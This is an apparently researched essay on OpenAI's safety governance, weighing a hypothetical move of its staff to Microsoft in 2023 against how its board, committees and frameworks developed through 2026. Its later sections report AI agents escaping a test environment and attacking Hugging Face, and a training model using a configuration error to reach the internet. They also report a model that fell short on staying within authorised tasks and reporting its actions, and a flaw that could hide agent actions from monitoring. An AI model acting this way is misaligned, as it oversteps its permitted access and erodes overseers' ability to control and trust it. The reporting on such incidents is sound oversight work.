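Murati described another lapse in a sworn video deposition, reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026). She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were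 not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, telling the jury that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. OpenAI had announced the model eleven days before the firing. If this was the model Murati meant, her testimony supports the claim that Altman made a false statement but contradicts the claim that there was no review. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits hired by Musk's side, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra reported that he was assuming Molo's account was true.

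Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". She worried that he would tell one colleague one thing and another the opposite, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. She did not accuse him of wanting to release something dangerous, but the model reached the joint board only because she distrusted what he had told her and called a lawyer.

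Toner had a low opinion of the reviews even when they took place. She testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there was no clear-cut way to test one for safety. The Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*, reports that she said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### What Microsoft had of its own

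Microsoft had more rules and committees for AI than most companies in 2023. Under its Responsible AI Standard, product teams had to assess the possible harms of a system before release and explain its limits to customers. An Office of Responsible AI worked with designated staff in each division to apply the standard. Hard cases could go to a Responsible AI Council. Microsoft had also run an AI Red Team since 2018, whose specialists attacked the company's own systems to find weaknesses.

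Smith and Scott chaired the council together. Lawyers under Smith had prepared the subsidiary, and Scott had publicly offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. If the new team had wanted to release a risky model, it would have sought approval from two men who had helped bring the team to Microsoft. They might well have refused, since they also had Microsoft's reputation to protect, but they would not have been as independent as an outside director.

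Microsoft wrote most of these rules for products. In its document to the British government, Microsoft says its work on the most advanced models builds on OpenAI's practices for developing them, and asks readers to consult the two companies' policies together. This division of labour made sense while OpenAI trained the models and Microsoft sold them. If the people who trained them had become Microsoft employees, Microsoft would have needed its own rules for training. In July 2023 it had promised that before releasing any highly capable new model it might train, it would let independent experts attack the model, but in October it was still building the capacity to do that.

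The launch of Bing Chat in February 2023 gives some idea of how the product rules worked. Microsoft and OpenAI staff tested the underlying model together, and Microsoft ran several rounds of tests on the chatbot before releasing it in stages. Some early users still got it to insult or threaten them, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. The review missed a conspicuous fault, but the staged release gave Microsoft a chance to correct it before many more people had access.

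A month later, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, the newsletter Platformer reported. The team had helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles to products. It once had about 30 members, but an earlier reorganisation had reduced it to seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules. The layoffs show that Microsoft could easily remove a safety team without any outsider's agreement, though they do not prove that it had stopped caring about safety.

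Microsoft's directors owed their duty to the company and its shareholders, and Nadella said in court that this was where Microsoft's responsibility lay. That duty would not have forced Microsoft to release a dangerous model, because courts give directors a lot of room to decide what is good for a company, and a disaster would have hurt shareholders too. But unlike at OpenAI, nobody at Microsoft had a duty to put humanity first when caution would cost shareholders money.

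### If nearly everyone had moved

The table shows what might have happened to each of OpenAI's safeguards in two cases. In the first, almost all 770 employees join Microsoft. In the second, a large group of researchers leaves and a smaller OpenAI carries on. The entries for both cases are inferences.

| Safeguard | What held it in place | If nearly everyone moved | If the staff divided | Who could enforce it |
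|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board's duty and power of dismissal | Legal entity | Stays, with hardly anyone to direct | Stays, over a smaller laboratory | Attorneys general for the duty, the directors for the power |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | Nonprofit's charter | Stays, with little research left to stop | Stays, and could still matter | Mainly the directors |
| Profit cap | Company agreements | Stays, but does not cover models Microsoft builds | The same | The nonprofit and others who signed |
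| Deployment Safety Board | Agreement between the companies | Microsoft could copy it, without an independent partner | Continues for OpenAI's models, between competitors | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Superalignment team | People | Could move as a group | Could split | Nobody outside its employer |
| 20% of computing power | OpenAI's budget | Microsoft would have to promise it again | Stays, perhaps with machines to spare | OpenAI's management |
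| Preparedness team | People and budget | Could move with its unfinished policy | Could split | Nobody outside its employer |

After a mass departure, OpenAI's directors would still have controlled ChatGPT and the company's copy of GPT-4. Refusing to train a more powerful model would have had no effect, because they would have had nobody left to train one. They would have had no authority over their former employees, who would have been working on the next model at Microsoft. The attorneys general could not have helped much, because they enforce a charity's duties against the charity and its directors, and Microsoft had never taken on those duties.

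The charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival would also have meant little, because OpenAI would no longer have been a serious competitor. Microsoft could have adopted the same promise for its subsidiary, but it would have been promising to hand its lead in AI to a company such as Anthropic. It is hard to imagine Nadella agreeing to that after he had objected to directors just for their ties to Google or Amazon.

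Microsoft could have reproduced the Deployment Safety Board more easily, because it would have employed most of the OpenAI staff who prepared the files, and they knew the procedure. But in the original arrangement, one company could object to what the other wanted to release, and neither employed the other's reviewers. In the subsidiary, everyone involved in a review would have worked for Nadella. The India test suggests that losing this outside check would have mattered less than it seems, because OpenAI's objection did not stop Microsoft then. The check may have mattered more when Microsoft could object to the release of an OpenAI model.

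The Superalignment team could have lost its promised computing power by moving to Microsoft. The promise came from OpenAI, and Microsoft owned the machines but had made no such promise to the team. A new promise would also have needed new wording, because OpenAI had offered 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount. If the new laboratory had ended up with five times as much computing power, that amount would have been only 4% of its total.

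It would have been hard to hold Microsoft to any such promise, because a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary chooses its directors and can replace them. Washington State, where Microsoft planned to register the subsidiary, lets companies register as "social purpose corporations", whose directors may pursue a stated public aim even if this reduces profit. There is no sign that Microsoft considered this option, and as the only shareholder it could have dropped the aim later.

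The employees had the best chance of holding Microsoft to safety commitments. They had just threatened to resign in numbers that could have ruined OpenAI, and Microsoft was prepared to spend about $25 billion to get them. Before signing their contracts, they could have demanded a fixed budget for safety research or a right for Sutskever's team to publish its objections. The staff letter contained no such conditions, which is unsurprising because it was addressed to OpenAI's board and the signatories wanted to stay at OpenAI. The employees' leverage would have shrunk once they had joined Microsoft and had shares there that vested over several years.

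On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that would require developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of safety tests to the government. The requirement would have applied to Microsoft as well as OpenAI, but the order did not give officials the power to stop a release.

### If the staff had divided

A divided staff is the more plausible of the two cases, because a core of researchers would probably have reached Microsoft well before anyone else. OpenAI would then have kept its legal safeguards and some of the people they applied to. It would also have had a sympathetic chief executive in Emmett Shear. As Patel and Nishball noted that Monday, he had said publicly that he wanted to slow down AI progress significantly.

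OpenAI's safety researchers would have had a difficult choice about whether to leave. Those who had joined because a charity controlled it had a reason to stay, but those who wanted to make the most advanced model safe had a reason to go wherever people were building it, which would soon have been Microsoft. The Superalignment team might have split along these lines, with its two leaders making different choices.

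If most safety staff had stayed at OpenAI, they might have had more computing power than before. OpenAI would have had little use for its training clusters without the researchers who trained large models, so it could have given the Superalignment team far more than its 20% share of computing power, provided it could still pay Microsoft for the machines. The team could also have experimented on GPT-4. But the team's results would have protected people only if Microsoft's new laboratory had used them, and that laboratory would have been run by people who had just left OpenAI when the team chose to stay.

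If most safety staff had left, OpenAI's directors would have had full authority over a laboratory with few experts to advise them. Whether or not they had left, the right to veto a model on behalf of the mission would have stayed at OpenAI, while Microsoft would have built the models that most needed that check.

The Deployment Safety Board would have become awkward, because Microsoft would have been reviewing the models of a company whose staff it was recruiting, and OpenAI would have been asking for access to its largest competitor's plans. Microsoft might have kept sending the board products based on GPT-4, because OpenAI still owned that model, but it probably would not have let OpenAI's reviewers delay a successor built by Microsoft's own employees.

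A shrunken OpenAI that no longer expected to build AGI first might have acted on its charter's promise by helping Anthropic, as the directors had briefly considered that weekend. It could have shared safety research straight away. A full merger would have needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft would by then have been competing with both companies.

### Why safety might have suffered

The absorption would have put Altman in charge of developing very powerful models at a company whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, trusted him. OpenAI's four other voting directors had just concluded that they could not trust him. In his report to them, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive" to developing safe AGI. McCauley said in her deposition that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe him. At Microsoft, the main person checking on Altman would have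 been Nadella, who suspected that the directors had fired him out of jealousy.

Nadella emphasised speed when he welcomed Altman, saying he looked forward to having him as chief executive of the new group, "setting a new pace for innovation". The analysts Patel and Nishball expected Microsoft to offer large incentive payments for the team's "huge bets and risks", which would encourage its members to "do what they do best, accelerate". They thought this was good news, though nobody has confirmed such payments. If they were right about the pay, a researcher who wanted to hold back a model for three months would also have been asking colleagues to accept a delay in their payments.

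People who make this argument often cite Nadella's testimony that he "didn't think the challenge was safety". According to Luciano-Adams, he described the challenge as ensuring that the board had the maturity "to make sure OpenAI doesn't blow up".

Nadella was talking about directors for OpenAI, not plans for the subsidiary, so his testimony is only indirect evidence. His view was also reasonable in November 2023. Lightcap had told the staff that the firing had nothing to do with safety, and Toner later said the reason was a lack of trust. But Nadella was choosing people to oversee a company that was trying to build AGI, and he treated its safety as something other people had under control. If he saw the subsidiary the same way, he would have given it capable managers and plenty of computing power, but would have had no particular reason to recreate an independent body that could stop its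 work.

The day after the settlement, Fortune (2023) predicted that the episode would take OpenAI "further away from its safety-first roots" and that Nadella would meet less resistance to his need for speed. If Microsoft had absorbed OpenAI's staff instead, there would have been no nonprofit board left to resist him.

### Why it might not have

The strongest reply begins with the safety staff, whose knowledge is mostly in their heads and most of whom probably signed the letter. Sutskever signed, as did Lilian Weng, who led work on the safety of OpenAI's released models. Leike wrote publicly that the board should resign. No breakdown of the other signatures by team is available, but only 23 employees had not signed by Monday evening. If 60 people at OpenAI worked on safety, at least 37 of them had signed, even in the very unlikely case that all 23 were safety researchers.

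These signatures show that the people who worried most about AI did not, as a group, side with the directors. They are much weaker evidence that those people wanted to work at Microsoft. They had the same reasons as everyone else to sign in the hope of restoring OpenAI, and some had joined because it was not an ordinary company. A team's influence also depends on the company it works in. Sutskever could help remove OpenAI's chief executive because he was a director, whereas at Microsoft he could have raised objections only as a senior employee.

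Nadella had also promised the group the same independence as GitHub, LinkedIn and Mojang, including a culture of its own. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Robison, 2023) quotes Altman's reply, "The mission continues." If OpenAI's caution was part of its culture, an independent group could have kept it.

Independence from Microsoft might have included independence from its safety reviews, which weakens this argument. A group with its own culture under Altman would have been free to be more or less careful than Microsoft. Microsoft could also have withdrawn its promise of independence at any time. In August 2025, when GitHub's chief executive announced that he was leaving, Microsoft moved GitHub into one of its AI divisions and did not replace him.

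Microsoft's money could have paid for more safety research as well as larger models. The team would not have needed to sell subscriptions or worry about the next funding round, so it might have had one less reason to hurry. Microsoft could also have given the researchers more computing power, but Campbell doubted that they needed it. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI products required large amounts of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

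The best argument that little would have been lost is that OpenAI's board already had little control in practice. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure could "resist pressure from investors", but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. Altman had not kept them informed about ChatGPT's release, the India test or the GPT-4 enhancements. When the directors used their greatest power and fired him, they had to take him back within five days. This record makes it harder to argue that the absorption would have destroyed an effective safeguard.

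Toner and McCauley came to distrust that kind of safeguard. In May 2024 they argued in The Economist that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" was not enough without regulation, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). Microsoft's document for the British government had also supported licensing the most powerful models, so the directors and the company that helped to defeat them both supported some form of regulation. A government licensing system would have applied to the researchers' work at either company, but none existed in November 2023.

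The board's weakness makes the loss smaller but does not remove it. OpenAI and Microsoft had much the same reasons to be careful with an ordinary product, because a chatbot that misbehaves loses customers and attracts bad press. But if a model made a great deal of money and was dangerous in a way that customers didn't notice, OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to refuse it, even if they might have lost the fight that followed. Nadella could have refused it too, but nobody could have required him to.

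## What became of safety governance after Altman returned

Altman's return kept OpenAI under a charity's control, but over the next three years OpenAI changed or dropped many of the safeguards it had in November 2023. A fair assessment of what an absorption would have lost therefore compares a Microsoft subsidiary with OpenAI as it actually developed. If Microsoft had closed a safety team that OpenAI itself closed six months later, the loss would have been six months of that team's work.

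The comparison is imperfect because the crisis influenced how OpenAI developed. Toner and McCauley lost their seats in the settlement, and the directors who followed them had just seen a board lose a fight with its own staff. Some of the later losses may have resulted from how the crisis ended.

### The new board and the review of the firing

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation that the settlement had promised and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had fired Altman over a breakdown in trust, not over product safety or finances. They thought the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

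OpenAI published only a summary of the lawyers' review, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the lawyers gave to matters such as the GPT-4 approvals that Altman had misreported to the directors. Altman rejoined the board the same day, less than four months after the old directors had secured his exclusion from it as one of their few gains in the settlement.

By September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and only Altman and D'Angelo had served before the firing. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The most recent of the six, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, joined in July as the company prepared for a possible stock market listing, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. Both banks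 are OpenAI customers. Such ties are more common now than in 2023, when D'Angelo's company Quora already sold access to OpenAI's models.

In late November 2023 OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on its board, with access to meetings and confidential papers. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it was confident in the new board's direction. By then competition authorities in Britain, the United States and the European Union were examining the partnership, which probably made the seat's drawbacks greater than its benefits. Microsoft would have had warning of another surprise dismissal through the seat, but it gave no one a new power to stop a model.

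### The Superalignment team and its computing power

Sutskever and Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Later that month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20% of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

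If that report is right, the team had little computing power for Microsoft to take away. The team might even have done better at Microsoft, which owned the machines and wanted to attract OpenAI's researchers, or Microsoft might have closed it just as quickly. Either way, OpenAI's independence preserved this safeguard for only six months.

Safety researchers have continued to leave since then. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced their departure in July 2026, days before the company's most serious security incident.

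### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI finished the *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that its Preparedness team had begun in October 2023. OpenAI (2025) dates the first version to December 2023, a month after the crisis. The framework ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

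Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations. A committee of the board then oversees those decisions. Microsoft could easily have copied the first two steps, since employees carry them out, but it had no equivalent of a board committee that answers to a charity.

The framework did not yet describe safeguards for a model at the Critical level, so OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026 the company placed its new model, Astra, at that level for cyberattacks without having made the update. Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards. However, OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework, and it restricted Astra's training in the meantime.

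In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. Under California's law, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly covers models released to outsiders. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, but promises that appear only in that older document are harder for California to enforce.

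### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after news broke that it had dissolved the Superalignment team. The committee's first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). It could only make recommendations to the full board, and as a member, Altman was helping to oversee his own decisions.

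In September 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, had joined OpenAI's board a month earlier. Altman left the committee as part of the change.

Kolter's position became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. He is the director whose job is most clearly separate from the company's commercial interests. The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the corporation's. He may attend all the corporation's board meetings as an observer and receives the papers its directors regularly get.

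### The October 2025 restructuring

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, a stake worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Microsoft received about 27%. Both percentages have probably fallen since, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of it bought new shares, Not For Private Gain puts the foundation's stake at 22.3%, or about $190 billion. The same arithmetic gives Microsoft about 23%, unless it bought more. During the trial, OpenAI's representatives valued the foundation's stake at nearly $200 billion, which fits 22.3% better than 26%.

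The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares and does not depend on those percentages. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), those shares give the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors. The board can also remove directors, though the memorandum doesn't describe that power as exclusive. The corporation needs the foundation's consent to create shares that would let investors vote on directors.

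These are the main safety terms of the memorandum:

- The corporation's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
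- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors.
- The corporation must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission.

Delaware's attorney general obtained similar terms. Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the corporation's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

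On paper, the committee's right to halt a release is more specific than anything OpenAI had in 2023. The old board could enforce its wishes only by threatening to dismiss Altman, and it had no committee of its own to examine releases. But the old capped-profit company put the mission above investors' interests in everything it did. The new corporation's directors must set aside shareholders' interests only on "safety and security" issues, and OpenAI has not publicly explained what that phrase covers. It clearly includes whether to release a model that can write dangerous malware, but it is much less clear whether it includes signing a contract with the Pentagon or building a larger data centre to get ahead of Google.

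The consumer advocate Robert Weissman thinks the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Altman's firing in November 2023 complicates this claim, since the nonprofit plainly tried to impose its judgment. But the attempt failed, so it doesn't refute Weissman's larger point that the nonprofit lacks real control.

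In September 2026 Not For Private Gain checked 20 terms of the agreements with the attorneys general. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, meaning outsiders had no particular reason to suspect a breach but could do little to confirm compliance. It had doubts about most of the other seven. Nine of the ten directors served on both boards, and there was no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff to help it oversee the corporation. Taylor testified at the trial that the corporation "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit had the right to stop the corporation's products.

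OpenAI has since strengthened the committee. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither the AI industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He did not mention a seat on the corporation's board. If he has none, he is also the second separate director the nonprofit needed by late October.

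### Who stopped the models in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had delayed others by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain reports that he said nobody had pushed back. He did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delays lasted days or months, or whether OpenAI would have waited anyway.

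A much harder challenge came that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later, before the main attack. Nobody has said whether the committee knew about these earlier problems, but OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

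The company then stopped or delayed its own work several times.

| When | What stopped | Who decided, as far as is known | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | Two models | The committee formally requested the delays | No details are public |
| August | Some training and testing of Astra and cyber models | OpenAI's management | Its largest training run restarted on 28 August |
| 20 September | Training and testing of its most capable models | OpenAI's management | Training resumed on 1 October |
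| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's management, with any part the committee played undisclosed | OpenAI was still citing it as a model held back on 18 November |

In August OpenAI required its strictest security for Astra because the model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it paused work that didn't yet meet that standard. In September it paused training after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's later disclosure. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems and fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training 11 days later.

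The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was different because it concerned a product. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company and doesn't mention the committee.

Management probably made all three decisions. The Preparedness Framework leaves such decisions to the company's leadership, and OpenAI described the pauses as things "we" had done. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. "May" is weak wording, given that the committee has a right of approval. Part-time directors are also unlikely to have ordered an emergency training halt themselves.

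The committee may still have had some influence over GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. The public learned of its two earlier delays only because Kolter had to testify, so its silence in September doesn't show that it did nothing. Managers might also have held the model back because they expected the committee to object.

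These pauses show that OpenAI will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. They are weak evidence for the value of nonprofit control, because Nadella could have ordered the same pauses at Microsoft after a similar incident. The committee's independence would matter most if it blocked a release that management wanted, and there is no public example of it doing so.

### Outside assessors and three dismissals

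Later news is mixed on how much outsiders and employees can check OpenAI's decisions. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, announced on 22 October that they had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

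In November OpenAI invited METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations to work inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's team will have six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September.

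Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had been its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They wrote to the Safety and Security Committee that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and maintained that they had followed the company's norms at the time (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

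The two public statements aren't enough to settle that dispute. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from reporting problems, and a part-time committee can hardly stop a problem that nobody tells it about. Employees still have some collective influence. According to the letter, 394 of OpenAI's staff had signed a petition for a slower pace of development.

### Whether independence was worth preserving

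The case for OpenAI's independence rests mostly on legal rights. An OpenAI committee can halt a release without considering shareholders, and has asked for delays at least twice. Two attorneys general receive advance notice of major changes, and California can sue OpenAI if it breaks the agreement. These rights exist because a charity still controlled the business in 2025 and OpenAI did not want the attorneys general to oppose its restructuring. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, neither official would have had much to bargain with. The foundation would also lack its stake, which is worth nearly $200 billion. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, partly on making society more resilient to AI.

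A sceptic can answer that OpenAI lost most of its important safeguards anyway. The Superalignment team lasted only six months after the crisis and apparently never received most of the computing power it was promised. The profit cap is gone. Nearly every director of the nonprofit is also a director of the business it oversees. The Hugging Face attack happened under the new safety terms, and management seems to have ordered the pauses that followed. On this view, if the staff had moved to Microsoft, much the same managers would have made much the same decisions, with fewer committees involved.

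The right to halt a release may be more useful than the 2023 board's experience suggests, though the sceptic is largely right about the people, the computing power and the profit cap. That board tried to remove a popular chief executive, which threatened everyone's equity. Delaying one model for a month threatens much less, and employees are unlikely to resign en masse over it. A narrow power that directors can use several times a year might restrain a company better than a sweeping one they can hardly use. The gain would still be modest, and it depends on Kolter's committee being willing to refuse a release that Altman wants.

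The entries for Microsoft in the table are inferences.

| Safeguard | OpenAI in November 2023 | Likely state inside Microsoft | OpenAI in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty to the mission | Covered everything the board did | Left behind with the charity, which would have had few staff to direct | Still binds the nonprofit's board; the corporation's directors must ignore shareholders only on safety and security |
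| Power to stop a release | Board could instruct or dismiss the chief executive | Held by Microsoft's managers | Committee can require a halt; two formal requests for delay are known |
| Promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival | In the charter, though Microsoft could veto a merger | Little or no effect on Microsoft's new laboratory | Still in the charter, with no published plan for using it |
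| Profit cap | In force | No effect on models Microsoft built | Abolished in October 2025 |
| Deployment Safety Board | Reviewed major models, with lapses | Possibly copied, but without an independent partner | Present role unclear; the California memorandum does not mention it |
| Superalignment team | Active, with a promise of 20% of computing power | Possibly moved as a group, needing a new promise | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, reportedly without keeping the promise |
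| Preparedness work | New team with an unfinished policy | Possibly continued, with only Microsoft's managers above it | Framework in use under the committee's oversight; no safeguards for Critical models as of early September |
| Outside oversight | Attorneys general had general powers over charities | No charity regulator over the new laboratory | Specific agreements with two attorneys general, and four assessors working inside the company |
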